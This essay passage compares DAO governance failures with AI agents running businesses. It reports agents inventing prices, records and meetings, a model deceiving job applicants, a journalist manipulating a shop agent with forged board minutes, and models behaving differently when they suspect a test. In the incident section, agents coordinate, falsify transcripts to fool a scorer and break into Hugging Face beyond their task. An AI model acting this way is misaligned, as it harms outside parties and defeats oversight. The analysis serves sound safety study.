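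Claude Opus 5 behaved much as this would predict. It knew of a law against price-fixing but still proposed arrangements with the same effect. Opus 5.5 did not, although it had the same goal and nothing in the simulation enforced the law. Training can evidently make a model refuse a profitable opportunity. But Opus 5.5 also invented price histories, so an owner could not have inferred from its refusal to collude that it would deal honestly with suppliers.

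The alternative is a rule that software enforces regardless of what the manager decides, as a smart contract does. The owner of a vending machine could have the payment system automatically refund a customer when a sensor detects a stuck drink, so the manager couldn't refuse. Purchasing software could attach the latest invoice to every message that mentions a current price, which would have exposed the false $1.00 price for soda.

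Such mechanisms work only for facts that a computer can record. A sensor can detect a stuck can, but someone still has to judge a complaint that a sandwich tasted stale. The manager may also shift its misconduct to areas the mechanism does not cover, for example by lying about how much it expects to order next year. And if the mechanism's rules contain a mistake, the software will enforce it, as The DAO's contract did. An owner therefore needs both a manager with some restraint of its own and firm limits on the most damaging actions.

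### AI voters

DAO developers have considered using AI agents to address low turnout. Rizvi describes proposals for agents that vote on members' behalf, assess risks or check a proposal before the contract executes it. Rizvi also cites a finding by Capponi and colleagues that AI voters can closely match the outcomes of human token-weighted votes.

Cong and colleagues found that nearly every proposal written by proposal managers passed. A program that voted yes to everything would have matched almost all of those outcomes, including any that approved disguised thefts, so matching the human result is a modest achievement when approval rates are this high. For safety, it matters more how an AI voter handles the few proposals that members ought to reject. A token-weighted result also mostly reflects the wishes of the largest holders, so an AI voter that reproduces it may model those holders well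 while representing other members poorly.

In early 2026, Buterin, who has also criticized token-holder voting, proposed that people use personal AI voters and objected to making an AI system the government. A member can correct a personal voter alone, by changing its instructions or switching it off, but has to persuade the other members before changing a single AI system that decides for everybody.

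Personal AI voters could make a takeover much more expensive. In the hypothetical DAO with one million tokens, 31,501 votes are enough to win when turnout is 6.3 percent. If every holder had an AI that voted on every decision, an attacker would need 500,001 votes. But the AI voters would not change who owns the tokens, so a holder with 40 percent of them would still have 40 percent of the votes.

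The voters could also share a weakness. *Slaying the Dragon* observes that only a few companies have the expertise and capital to train the large models on which most AI systems depend. If members with 600,000 tokens all used the same model, an attacker who found wording that deceived it could win all 600,000 votes. Human voters are less likely to make the same mistake at the same time. Buterin advised in 2016 that separate teams should build the same component, and the same reasoning would favor members using different models.

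### A small model as a judge

Rizvi tested AI in a different role, as an adjudicator that decides whether a proposal violates a DAO's constitution. The model, Qwen-3.5-9B, is small enough to run on a personal computer, so each operator in a blockchain network could run a copy and the DAO would not depend on an AI company's servers. The network would act on a ruling only if enough copies produced it, typically more than half or two-thirds.

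The test used ten proposals that members of Optimism, a blockchain project with a written constitution, had already passed. Rizvi made a second version of each with an added "sustainability clause" allowing the project's foundation to take tokens from anyone who had not voted for six months. The clause violated the constitution's protection of property, but its wording made it sound like a benefit to the community. The model had to uphold the originals and strike down the altered versions. Rizvi also used a proposal about buying back tokens as a case study with no clear answer.

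Qwen can either answer immediately or first write out a chain of reasoning. Rizvi ran each of the 21 proposals 20 times in each mode, which makes 840 rulings. The results for the original and altered proposals were:

| | Immediate answer | Reasoning first |
|---|---|---|
| Originals upheld | 200 of 200 | 151 of 200 |
| Originals struck down | 0 | 0 |
| Originals with no valid ruling | 0 | 49 |
| Altered proposals struck down | 200 of 200 | 137 of 200 |
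| Altered proposals upheld | 0 | 3 |
| Altered proposals with no valid ruling | 0 | 60 |

Across all 21 proposals, an immediate answer took 12.8 seconds on average and an answer after reasoning took 226.4 seconds. Rizvi concludes that small models in this role do better when they answer immediately than when they reason first.

Of the reasoning model's 291 valid rulings, 288 were right. Nearly all its failures were cases in which it never gave a usable answer, and the experiment counted a run as a failure if the model reached a limit of 8,000 tokens, the short pieces of text that models read and write. A higher limit might have prevented some of these failures, but probably not all, since the failed runs contained no more reasoning on average than the runs that correctly struck down the clause.

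The perfect score in the other column is also limited evidence, because all ten altered proposals contained the same clause. The 200 correct rulings show that the model reliably detected one trick. A real attacker would try different wordings until one worked. Because every copy of the model gave the same answer in every trial, a wording that deceived one copy would probably deceive the whole network.

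The DAO's default when its adjudicator gives no answer matters as much as the adjudicator's error rate. If a missing ruling blocked a proposal, the reasoning model would have let through three of the 200 altered proposals and held up 49 of the 200 legitimate ones. If a missing ruling let a proposal proceed, 63 of the altered ones would have passed. Designers of a DAO have to choose this default in advance, as does anyone who has one AI agent check another's payments.

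Rizvi warns that a delay of nearly four minutes would let traders profit by acting before the ruling. The delay matters less for most DAOs, because votes stay open for days and the adjudicator could start when a proposal appears. But even 13 seconds would have been too long to stop an attack like the one on Beanstalk, which took place within a single transaction.

*Slaying the Dragon* warns more generally that AI in DAOs could reduce human oversight and make decisions harder to understand. It adds that the effect depends on the design, and that AI could also help more people participate. Rizvi's data include a small example of why oversight is difficult. The model reported its confidence in each ruling on a scale from 0 to 1. With reasoning turned on, its confidence averaged 0.946 when it correctly struck down an altered proposal and 0.950 in the three cases where the clause deceived it.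 Three cases are too few to establish a pattern, but a human supervisor who checked only the low-confidence rulings would probably have missed all three errors.

### Models that suspect a test

A simulation is a good guide to an AI manager only if the manager would behave the same way outside it. Andon Labs, which made Vending-Bench, acknowledged that "models behave differently in simulation" in slides published in 2026 by AI Engineer, an industry conference. The company quoted Claude Fable 5, which reasoned that it could skip a payment because the customers were "part of the simulation anyway".

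A test may exaggerate a model's willingness to harm real customers if the model treats the customers in the test as imaginary. People who lie in the board game Diplomacy, which rewards broken promises, are not thought dishonest. But this defense applies to a model only if it can reliably tell when it is in a game. A model that handles a company's email receives text from suppliers and customers both in tests and in real use, and if it mistook a real customer for a simulated one, the customer would lose real money.

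Suspicion of being tested can also make a model behave better. In one of the honeypot tasks, peralice added a line identifying the environment as part of a benchmark that measured agent behavior. Fable 5.2 then cheated in 7 percent of attempts, down from 34 percent. The line barely affected its predecessor, Fable 5.1, whose rate fell from 57 percent to 53 percent. A safety test that Fable 5.2 recognized would therefore have missed about four-fifths of its cheating in that task.

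The two effects work in opposite directions because Fable 5 thought that nobody would be hurt, while Fable 5.2 read in the added line that somebody was watching its conduct. A researcher who knows only that a model suspected a test cannot tell whether the result makes the model look better or worse than it is.

Anthropic has measured how often its models suspect they are being tested. The LessWrong contributor cheema (2026) cites the figures for Claude Mythos 5.2 in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*. An investigator used tools that reveal some of a model's internal states, and a judge model then scored each transcript from an automated audit. In 43 percent of the transcripts, awareness of a test was linked to a specific choice the model made, compared with 32 percent for Opus 5. cheema objects that Anthropic gave little or no estimate of how, or how much, this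 awareness changed the model's behavior. Researchers could find out by running the same task with and without signs of a test, much as peralice did with a single line.

Suspicion of being tested can worsen an AI manager's performance as well as disguise how it would normally behave. According to 新智元's *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026), a Chinese news report, Fable 5.2 knew that it was taking Vending-Bench and remembered details from the paper about it. The model took a supplier's closure for a trap and treated customers' complaints as exam questions. It was partly right, since the designers had written such events into the test. But it placed only small orders, missed out on wholesale prices, bargained weakly and finished 12th. The low rank may be weak evidence of how Fable 5.2 would run a machine that it believed was real.

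The simulation would differ from a real business in other ways even if the model suspected nothing. A real wholesaler might ask to see the invoice behind a false quote that a simulated supplier accepts, and simulated customers cannot sue. A run of Vending-Bench also contains only 3,000 to 6,000 messages, or about eight to 16 per simulated day, which is a light workload for an AI agent. The simulated year has a fixed end, after which a supplier's trust is worth nothing to the manager, so the manager has a reason to cheat in the last weeks that it would not have in a continuing business. The fixed end cannot explain all of the deception, because Opus 5.5 told its lie about the $1.00 soda on the sixth day.

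## What real AI-run businesses and agent incidents show

An AI agent managing a real shop cannot dismiss its customers as part of a simulation, and its mistakes cost somebody money. Since 2025 a few operators have let agents run small businesses, and in July 2026 a large group of agents broke into another company's computers. Comparing these cases with DAOs is easier if we sort them by who started the trouble and whether the agent knew what it was doing. An incompetent agent tries to do what its owner wants and gets it wrong. A manipulated agent does harm because somebody has deceived or persuaded it. An agent commits self-started misconduct when it knowingly breaks a rule or deceives someone without outside encouragement.

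### Anthropic's office shop

In early 2025, Anthropic and Andon Labs put a small refrigerator, baskets and an iPad for self-checkout in Anthropic's San Francisco office and had an AI agent run the shop. The agent, nicknamed Claudius, ran on Claude Sonnet 3.7. According to the instructions that the programmer Simon Willison quotes in *Project Vend*, Claudius owned the machine, had to make a profit and would go bankrupt if its balance fell below zero.

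Claudius could search the web, choose stock, change prices, keep notes and talk with customers on Slack. It could not send real email. Its messages went to Andon Labs, which posed as the wholesaler without telling it and sent people to restock the shelves.

Anthropic reported in June that the shop lost money. For a time, Claudius told customers to pay into an account that did not exist. One customer offered $100 for a six-pack of the Scottish soft drink Irn-Bru, which sells for $15 online, and Claudius replied only that it would keep the request in mind. After an employee jokingly asked for a tungsten cube, others wanted metal cubes too, and Claudius quoted prices without checking what the cubes cost. The shop's value fell most steeply when Claudius bought many cubes and priced them below what it had paid.

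Customers also asked for discounts and got them. Claudius offered 25 percent off to Anthropic employees, who made up about 99 percent of its customers. An item that cost the shop $8 and normally sold for $10 would sell for $7.50, a loss of 50 cents. When an employee questioned the policy, Claudius agreed and announced it would eliminate discount codes, but within days it was offering them again.

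It did some things well. It quickly found suppliers for unusual products, started taking pre-orders when a customer suggested it, and refused orders for sensitive items.

On March 31, 2025, Claudius invented a conversation with a nonexistent Andon Labs employee. When a real employee corrected it, it threatened to find another restocking service. The next morning it promised to deliver goods in person, wearing a blue blazer and a red tie. Staff pointed out that it could not wear clothes, and it tried to email Anthropic's security team. Its notes then recorded a meeting that never took place, in which security explained the confusion as an April Fool's joke, and it went back to work. Anthropic could not say what had triggered the episode. Smart contracts don't invent data in this way, though they can act on false data that someone gives them.

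Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) describes a second phase in which Claudius ran on newer models, Sonnet 4.0 and then 4.5. It could see what it had paid for each item, track customers and orders, and collect payment before ordering. It still had to check with a person before buying anything. New instructions required it to research a product's price and delivery time before making an offer. Prices rose and customers waited longer, but most of the loss-making weeks disappeared, and the business opened machines in New York and London. Anthropic ranks these required procedures among its most effective changes.

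A second agent, Seymour Cash, joined as chief executive to set targets and impose discipline. Discounts fell by about 80 percent, but Seymour approved about eight requests to treat customers leniently for each one it refused. Refunds tripled and store credits doubled. A 25 percent discount on a $10 item costs the shop $2.50, while a full refund costs $10, so the shop saved little overall. Anthropic suspects that the business started making money despite its chief executive. Some nights the two agents exchanged messages about "eternal transcendence" for hours. Both used the same underlying model and shared many of its blind spots.

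Anthropic changed the model, the tools and the instructions during the same period, so nobody can say how much each contributed. Many customers had also grown tired of pressing Claudius for deals.

The two agents still made mistakes that a cautious human manager might not. They were ready to sign a contract fixing the January price of 400 pounds of onions at $0.65 a pound, until an employee told them about a 1958 American law against onion futures. After a report of shoplifting, Claudius offered an employee $10 an hour to be its security officer, though it had no authority to hire anyone and the offer was below California's minimum wage. In both cases, an employee who happened to know the rule caught the mistake.

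### A shop and a café with employees

Andon Labs then gave AI managers more money and human staff. In spring 2026 it opened Andon Market, a San Francisco shop that sells games, tote bags and household goods. KTVU's *New store managed by AI agents opens in San Francisco* reports that the owners gave an agent called Luna $100,000, a three-year lease and the goal of making a profit. Luna advertised jobs, interviewed applicants and hired some of them. It also made staff scheduling mistakes and placed large, unnecessary orders, including for candles (Bloomberg, *An AI Agent Takes Over a Store and Orders Too Many Candles*, 2026).

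Luna expected to make a profit within three months, but the founders thought a profit that soon was unlikely. *On Running a Real Business*, a post on the shop's website in Luna's name, claimed after 13 days that revenue was growing, but acknowledged that some customers came because they were curious about the AI.

An AI manager's account of its own success is weak evidence. The journalist Evan Ratliff staffed a start-up, HurumoAI, with AI agents and found that they reported progress on work they had not done. The false reports could also stay in an agent's memory, and the agent would later treat them as facts. Ratliff was still in charge and could check their claims, but an owner who relied only on the agents' reports would have had trouble telling invented results from real ones.

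Such inventions, like Claudius's meeting with security, may be incompetence rather than lies by Andon Labs' standard, since the agents may not have made them up on purpose. Luna's conduct toward job applicants is harder to excuse because it was deliberate. According to daily.dev's *We gave an AI a 3 year retail lease in SF*, a summary of Andon Labs' announcement, Luna chose not to tell candidates it was an AI when it judged that doing so would make hiring harder. This served the shop at the applicants' expense, much like the false prices that simulated managers gave their suppliers.

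Andon Labs' café in Stockholm opened in mid-April 2026 under an agent called Mona, which ran on Google's Gemini model. Human baristas made the coffee, and Mona handled hiring, contracts and stock. PYMNTS's *Andon Labs Handed an AI a Café and Business Boomed* reports sales of 44,000 kronor in two weeks. AP (2026) put total sales at a little over $5,700 some weeks after the opening, but described the café as struggling to make money. Less than $5,000 remained of the starting budget, which was more than $21,000 according to UNB. New cafés usually spend heavily before they have many customers, so it is too early to tell whether these figures reflect bad management or ordinary opening costs.

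The orders are better evidence. *Our AI started a cafe in Stockholm* (Willison, 2026) quotes Andon Labs' account of them. Mona bought 120 eggs for a café without a stove. When the staff objected, it suggested using the high-speed oven, and they explained that the eggs would probably explode. Because fresh tomatoes were spoiling too quickly, it ordered 22.5 kilograms of canned ones for fresh sandwiches. It also bought 6,000 napkins and 3,000 nitrile gloves. The baristas displayed the oddest purchases to customers on a shelf they called the "Hall of Shame".

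Mona's mistakes also took up other people's time. It applied to the police for an outdoor seating permit with a sketch of a street it had never seen, and the police sent the sketch back for revision. It often sent suppliers several emails headed "EMERGENCY" to cancel or change its orders. Willison objects that these people never agreed to take part in an experiment, and thinks a person should approve any message or action that affects outsiders. PYMNTS also reports that Mona impersonated two employees in emails to city regulators. That was misconduct if Mona knew whose names it was using. Under Willison's rule, someone would have had a chance to stop those emails.

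Andon Labs' co-founder Lukas Petersson describes these businesses as having no human "decision-makers", according to Fortune (2026). A lead agent acts as chief executive, and others handle purchasing, logistics and customer messages. But Andon Labs provided the money, set the goal, formally employs the staff and has built in protections for them. Like the developers of many DAOs, it has kept important powers outside the system that makes the daily decisions. This helps protect staff if an AI manager makes a mistake, such as misreading a schedule, but it also means that neither business tests what an AI manager would do without human backing.

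### Forged board papers in a newsroom

Customers in Anthropic's office could easily talk Claudius into things, and some went beyond asking for discounts. While staff were voting on a name for the new chief executive, one employee claimed that a whole part of the company had voted for "Big Dawg", which a colleague called Mihir had suggested. Claudius accepted this without evidence. After someone proposed changing the name to "Big Mihir", Claudius mistook the vote on a name for an election and announced that Mihir had won the job. The people supervising the project had to restore Seymour as chief executive. A DAO's voting contract would have ignored the employee's claim, because it counts only votes that token holders have cast.

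Anthropic then arranged a trial that it did not control. For three weeks from mid-November 2025, Claudius ran a vending operation in the newsroom of The Wall Street Journal, where the columnist Joanna Stern stocked the shelves and recorded the inventory. The cabinet had no locks or sensors. Claudius started with $1,000 and could spend up to $80 on a single purchase, according to Slashdot's *Anthropic's AI Lost Hundreds of Dollars Running a Vending Machine*.

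The first version, which used Sonnet 3.7, kept to its rules while only a few people could talk to it. Then nearly 70 journalists joined the chat. Over more than 140 messages, the reporter Katherine Long persuaded Claudius that it was a Soviet vending machine from 1962, and it declared a day of free goods. Another journalist accused it of breaking a company rule he had made up about disclosing someone's identity in the chat, and demanded that it stop charging for goods. Claudius cut every price to zero. It also approved the purchase of a PlayStation 5, a live fish and several bottles of wine, and gave them all away. By then it was more than $1,000 in the red. A PlayStation costs several times the $80 spending limit, so either the limit failed or a person let the order through.

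The second version used Sonnet 4.5 and had a second agent, Seymour Cash. Seymour ended the free offer, and for a while Claudius turned down requests for special treatment. Long then returned with a PDF describing the business as a public-benefit corporation whose purposes included fun for the newspaper's staff. She also provided forged minutes of a meeting where the board had supposedly suspended Seymour's power to approve decisions and stopped all for-profit sales. Claudius passed this on to Seymour, who accepted the decision after the two agents discussed it, and everything became free again.

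Long used forgery to deceive the manager about who was entitled to give it orders, and so captured the organization without changing its rules or acquiring any right to run it. Someone who buys governance tokens to capture a DAO, by contrast, obtains real votes under its rules, and the contract is correct to count them. The closest DAO cases are disguised proposals, such as the one at Yam Finance, in which the attacker also relied mainly on a false description.

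The costs differ even more. The votes that captured applications on Neutron cost $20,200, whereas Long's first campaign took only her time. If each of 140 messages took a minute, she spent a little over two hours. Forging a document with an AI model's help takes perhaps a few minutes. Votes also tend to cost more in a valuable DAO, but a forged resolution takes the same effort to write whether the manager controls $1,000 or $20 million.

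Long's colleagues knew who she was, but a stranger who forged company papers to empty a real business would be committing fraud and might have to give a name to receive the goods. The owner of a business with $20 million would presumably check more carefully too. Logan Graham, who leads the Anthropic team that ran the trial, told Stern that the model in the newsroom had fewer guardrails than the versions Anthropic sells. He and Andon Labs thought the long conversation might have exceeded what the model could keep track of. Newer models also don't give in to customers in the same way. Several of the 2026 models in the vending simulation refused customers refunds they were owed, whereas Anthropic thinks Claudius gave too much away because it had learned to be helpful.

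A better model would still have difficulty telling an owner's instructions from a customer's claims, because both reach it as text. An owner can separate them by requiring that changes to prices, powers or ownership come through a channel customers cannot write to. A company with a board could use a multisig, so that a resolution takes effect only when, for example, three of five directors have signed it with their own keys. Long's minutes would then have had no more authority than any other message in the chat.

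### Agents that organized themselves

The worst of these incidents happened in July 2026, when agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data. Nobody had to forge anything to start it, and OpenAI had not told the agents to do it. In August, OpenAI published its own findings, and METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, published those of an outside inquiry. Two METR staff members and a scientist from the AI safety group Redwood Research had worked at OpenAI for six days. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes what they found.

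OpenAI had started tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a set of cybersecurity tasks in which an agent must break into a program through one particular flaw and retrieve a code called a flag. Each agent was supposed to work alone. Some tasks may have had no solution, and agents that got stuck seldom gave up. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that none of the company's models had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and that 93 percent of the tasks the agents later discussed with each other were among those 198.

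On July 8, an agent with an impossible task discovered that it could leave messages in a software store that the other agents also used, and it asked them for ideas. Three hours later, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages. By July 13, about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. OpenAI later found that agents had built a similar message board during training in May and June. Engineers had wiped it in early July while repairing the store, and the new one appeared within days.

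The agents soon divided up the work. About ten hours after the first message, a new agent arrived with the same task as the board's founder and a much larger computing budget. The founder handed over its notes, and the new agent began assigning work to others. Wijk and colleagues estimate that it sent about a tenth of all assignments while it was active. Agents that accepted its assignments often passed parts of them on, and nine of 30 randomly sampled agents had received work that originated with it. Nobody had appointed it coordinator, but it had useful notes and could keep working longer than most, and the others went along with it.

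The agents adopted words such as HOLD, VETO and STOP to keep out of one another's way. When some agents impersonated others, the group devised a way to sign messages. Some agents recruited others that had nearly used up their budgets and pressed them to try experiments that would probably ruin the recruits' own chances but teach the group something. Axios' *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation* (2026) reports that one received a request to accept "permadeath". But agents also duplicated work, ignored requests to pause and blocked one another's projects.

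The agents wanted to pass the test without solving the tasks. They soon worked out how to produce the correct flags, but after reading a paper about ExploitGym, they believed the scorer would also check their transcripts to see whether they had used the required flaw. Wijk and colleagues conclude that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how this scorer worked, since the platform might hold records from other runs. OpenAI gives more weight to the search for ready-made solutions, but both accounts describe cheating.

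The agents also wrongly expected the scorer to check for cheating. OpenAI's version checked only the flag, so they could have submitted the flags they already had for full marks. Expecting a check did not make them give up cheating, and they tried to hide it instead. At least a fifth of the agents in the inquiry's data showed a clear interest in tampering with their transcripts. About 7 percent of the transcripts contained successful fakes, in which an agent appeared to run one command while running another. The fakes that the investigators found were small trials, and in the reasoning they read, the agents always meant to deceive the automated scorer, not people. An owner who announces that a program will audit an AI manager's records should consider that the manager may tamper with them.

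On July 11 one agent on the board found a way to extract data from Hugging Face, and more than 90 percent of the 533 agents then active joined in. About 700 took part overall. Many recognized that this went beyond their task. One reasoned that the attack was "outside intended scope" but that the task was impossible and its peers were already doing it. A few showed some restraint. One chose not to delete or restart Hugging Face's systems because of the ethical risks, but it continued to use its stolen access. Another dropped a plan to email a real person after a fellow agent vetoed it. Only a handful considered telling OpenAI about the attack, and none did.

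The counts of agents and messages are more reliable than the accounts of what individual agents were thinking. The three investigators had too much material to read, so they relied on summaries by agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, the model behind about 5 percent of the agents in the attack. They found several errors in this work and warn that the summaries may make the agents in the attack look more coordinated, or their motives more innocent, than they were.

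### How far a test resembles a company

When the trouble started, these agents were taking a hacking test with reduced safeguards, and many had been stuck for hours on tasks that no honest method would solve. They had no business to manage and no customers, payroll or bank account, so their position was very different from that of a shop manager that orders too many napkins. Only a small minority of the tens of thousands of agents used the message board, so the incident can't be used to estimate how often an AI manager would break into a supplier's computers.

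The incident is still evidence about AI-run organizations because the agents built something like one without being told to. They had a coordinator, specialists, working rules and shared resources, and they used them against a company unrelated to their task. Being in a test does not fully excuse the agents either, because many of them knew that Hugging Face was a real outside company. Claude Fable 5, in contrast, skipped a payment because it thought its customers were imaginary.

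The agents cooperated without instructions, but their training may explain why. OpenAI trains some models to delegate work to other agents and thinks this habit spread to situations where it was not wanted. An AI-run company with a lead agent and several subordinates needs models with the same training, so it could face the same problem. Its operator cannot prevent the agents from communicating and can only try to control what they do together.

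A company could also reproduce the pressure on the agents. Seymour Cash once gave Claudius a quarterly revenue target of $15,000 when sales stood at $2,649. Claudius is not known to have cheated to reach it, but it was a much weaker model. An owner who sets a target that no honest method can meet, and won't accept a report that it can't be met, puts a capable manager in much the same position as the agents on the 198 unsolved tasks.

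Such conduct can be uneven. In August 2026 the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, recorded 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 runs. About 92 percent of the runs contained none, so an owner who watched only one would probably have concluded that nothing was wrong. At Hugging Face, most agents never reached the message board, but nearly all of those active on it at the height of the attack took part. An agent's behavior on its own may be a poor guide to how it behaves among hundreds of others.

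One of the investigators, writing in a personal capacity on the blog Planned Obsolescence, called the incident a major warning shot, and OpenAI used the same phrase. The description is reasonable because the event proves that such incidents can happen, but how likely they are in an ordinary business remains unknown.

### Which failures have a counterpart in DAOs

| Kind of failure | Cases with AI agents | Nearest DAO cases |
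|---|---|---|
| Incompetence | Metal cubes below cost, eggs for a café without a stove | Software faults, such as Tally's reversed votes and the faulty prices at Aave |
| Manipulation by others | Forged board papers, the false vote for "Big Dawg" | Disguised proposals and, more loosely, bought votes |
| Self-started misconduct | The attack on Hugging Face, Luna's silence toward applicants | None by a smart contract, but several by people around one |

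Of the DAO failures, manipulation has the closest counterpart in AI-run businesses. Outsiders have tricked both DAO voters and AI managers by presenting a harmful decision as routine or legitimate, and they have tried again after failing. The DAO record is a fair guide to the kind of attack an AI-run company should expect, though the attack will probably cost less than it did in DAOs.

DAO failures are a weaker guide to incompetence in AI-run businesses. A faulty contract fails the same way until someone fixes it, whereas Claudius could agree that its discounts were a mistake and repeat them within days. But Anthropic reduced Claudius's losses with better tools and a few mandatory steps, while The DAO could not move its accounts into new code.

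Smart contracts have no aims, so the closest precedents for an AI starting misconduct on its own are people, such as the developer who took VPANDA's locked tokens or the managers who bought tokens before announcing good news. Part of the Hugging Face incident also fits Buterin's earlier collusion test, because OpenAI's evaluation depended on its participants acting separately.

Some cases belong under two headings. During the attack, one agent hesitated to run unauthorized code on Hugging Face's systems, and another posted the word GO with a six-minute deadline. The first agent was under pressure from another agent, but the group had started the misconduct itself. An investigator who looked only for an outside attacker would have found none, and one who questioned each agent separately might have heard hundreds of times that the agent was helping its peers.

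The contract that paid out The DAO's ether could not alter the blockchain's record of the payments, so investigators could reconstruct the theft step by step. The AI agents' own records are less reliable. Claudius wrote a meeting that never happened into its notes, and the agents at OpenAI learned to falsify parts of their transcripts. Anyone who investigates an AI-run company will need records that its manager cannot edit, such as bank statements or the supplier's copy of an invoice.

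## Stopping and reversing an organization: case reports compared

Records that a manager cannot edit help people reconstruct what happened, but by then the money may be gone. Limiting the damage requires an override, which means stopping, changing or reversing what an organization does from outside its normal decision process. People have overridden blockchain organizations several times, and the best-known case followed the theft from The DAO in June 2016.

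### How Ethereum's users undid the theft

The thief had to wait 27 days before withdrawing the stolen ether, and Ethereum's developers first tried to block the withdrawal permanently. On the day of the theft, Buterin announced a proposal to reject any transaction that took ether out of The DAO or a fund copied from it. This was a soft fork, a tightening of a blockchain's rules that takes effect once it is adopted by most miners, the operators whose computers add transactions to the ledger. It would give people time to decide what to do with the ether, but it would not reverse any transactions.

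In *DAO Wars*, Szilágyi (2016) explained how miners would vote on the freeze. Each block of transactions has a limit on computation, which miners can raise or lower slightly. Supporters of the freeze would lower the limit from 4.7 million units, and the freeze would begin if the limit was 4 million or less at block 1,800,000, about six days later. Miners who did nothing counted as opponents, and Ethereum users who didn't mine had no vote. The freeze would also have locked the funds of investors who had left The DAO honestly, until a later update released them.

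Two days before the deadline, Hacking Distributed showed that the freeze would expose Ethereum to a cheap attack. Senders normally pay for the computation they request, even if the transaction fails. Under the freeze, a sender could request a long calculation that ended in a forbidden withdrawal. Miners would have to run the whole calculation before they found the withdrawal, then discard the transaction without collecting a fee. An attacker could keep them so busy that most blocks would be empty. *Security Alert* (Lange, 2016) confirmed the flaw the same day and pointed out that nobody could withdraw the ether before July 14 anyway. Miners changed their votes within hours, and the freeze never began.

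That left a hard fork, a change that older software rejects, so everyone who wants to follow it must upgrade. *To fork or not to fork* (Wilcke, 2016) set out the plan on July 15. At block 1,920,000, new software would move all the ether in The DAO and its child funds into a recovery contract, where investors could exchange 100 DAO tokens for one ether. Wilcke wrote that no single body could make the decision, including the Ethereum Foundation, which supported the network's development. The foundation therefore relied on Carbonvote, a poll weighted by the ether each voter held, to determine whether Geth, its own software, would follow the fork by default.

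Few people took part at such short notice. Voters held 4.5 million ether, 5.5 percent of the supply, and those holding 87 percent of that ether favored the fork. One address supplied about a quarter of the votes in favor. Turnout was close to the 6.3 percent that Cong and colleagues later found in DAO votes. An op-ed writer in Bitcoin Magazine recalled that Buterin had described Carbonvote as an informal way to gauge opinion. The writer accepted that the foundation had acted in good faith, but objected that the system depended on it.

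The objection is fair, but the poll only set a default, and miners could still refuse the fork. Buterin (2016) reported in *Hard Fork Completed* that about 85 percent of miners followed it on July 20. That share is better evidence of acceptance than the poll, although some miners may have just kept the default.

The fork moved about 12 million ether, including what the thief had taken and what friendly hackers had moved out of the thief's reach. Investors had already received 4.5 million of it when Buterin wrote. Hacking Distributed had estimated that they would lose 30 to 100 percent of their money without a fork. The thief's transactions stayed in the ledger because the fork changed only the resulting balances, through a one-time exception to Ethereum's rules.

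Some miners and users rejected the exception and kept using the original ledger, now called Ethereum Classic, where the theft was never reversed. *Onward from the Hard Fork* (Buterin, 2016) explained that anyone who had owned ether before the fork now owned the same number of coins on each blockchain. The two blockchains accepted identical transactions, so someone who received a payment on one could copy it to the other and collect twice. The foundation backed the forked chain and advised users to move their Classic coins to separate accounts. Ethereum Classic fixed the copying problem in January 2017.

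### Bitcoin, Sui and Arbitrum

In March 2013, Bitcoin split because version 0.7 of its software used a database that could lock only 10,000 records at once, while version 0.8 did not. Pool operators ended the split within six hours. Andresen's *March 2013 Chain Fork Post-Mortem* (2013) puts about 60 percent of the network's computing power on the newer version's side. Princeton CITP's *Analyzing the 2013 Bitcoin fork* reproduces the chat in which developers and pool operators nevertheless decided to abandon that side. Version 0.8 could read both copies of the ledger and version 0.7 only one, so going back was the quicker way to reunite everyone. The operator of BTC Guild, a pool with 20 to 30 percent of the computing power, offered to move the majority to the older version's side single-handedly. The developers agreed about 40 minutes after recognizing the split. Bitcoin Magazine's *Bitcoin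 Network Shaken by Blockchain Fork* (2013) puts the cost at $26,000 in lost mining rewards, plus $10,000 that one user spent twice.

In May 2025 an attacker took $223 million from Cetus, an exchange on the Sui blockchain. Sui relies on validators, operators whose influence depends on how many coins they and their supporters have staked. Validators with more than a third of the stake began ignoring transactions from two of the attacker's addresses, according to cryptonews' *Sui Foundation stays neutral as $162m hack recovery goes to vote*. This froze $162 million, because Sui needs more than two-thirds of the stake to approve a transaction. Taking the money back required a change to Sui's software, so the validators voted on one. The Sui Foundation, which left its own stake out of the count, reported 90.9 percent in favor. The change let a designated address act as the attacker for only two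 transactions, which were published in advance. They sent the money to a wallet that needed four of six signatures, with two keys each held by Cetus, the foundation and the security firm OtterSec.

A smaller group acted after a $292 million theft from Kelp DAO in April 2026. The attacker had moved some of the proceeds to Arbitrum, a network built on Ethereum whose Security Council can act without a vote. The Block's *Arbitrum freezes $71 million worth of ETH stolen in Kelp DAO exploit* (2026) reports that the council moved 30,766 ether to a frozen wallet two days after the theft. The council did this without the attacker's private keys, which the law firm Travers Smith calls surprising and perhaps controversial in *DeFi exploits, on-chain interventions, and the private key*. Arbitrum's members later voted to give the ether to a recovery effort, with 91 percent in favor and most of the rest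 abstaining, according to The Block's *Arbitrum DAO approves $70 million ETH release for Kelp DAO recovery*. The freeze recovered about a quarter of what Kelp DAO had lost.

### Five conditions for an override

These overrides worked for similar reasons, and attempts in other DAOs failed when one of those reasons was missing.

| Condition | A case that met it | A case that did not |
|---|---|---|
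| Someone notices in time | Bitcoin users reported strange behavior about an hour into the split | Yuan Finance's developers had a veto but did not use it before the first theft |
| The harm is still pending | The DAO's thief had to wait 27 days | Beanstalk's attacker passed and executed a proposal in one transaction |
| Someone can reach the assets or actions | $162 million of the Cetus money was in two addresses on Sui | The validators did not freeze the other $61 million |
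| Someone has the power to act | BTC Guild could shift the majority of Bitcoin's computing power | Nobody could cancel Compound's vote in July 2024 |
| The organization's software does not work against the override | All the cases above | None among smart contracts |

An override succeeds only if all five conditions hold. If each held 90 percent of the time, independently of the others, an override would succeed only 59 percent of the time. Strengthening one condition helps little if another is usually missing. For example, Arbitrum's council could have acted on the first day, but it could not have frozen proceeds that the attacker kept on another network.

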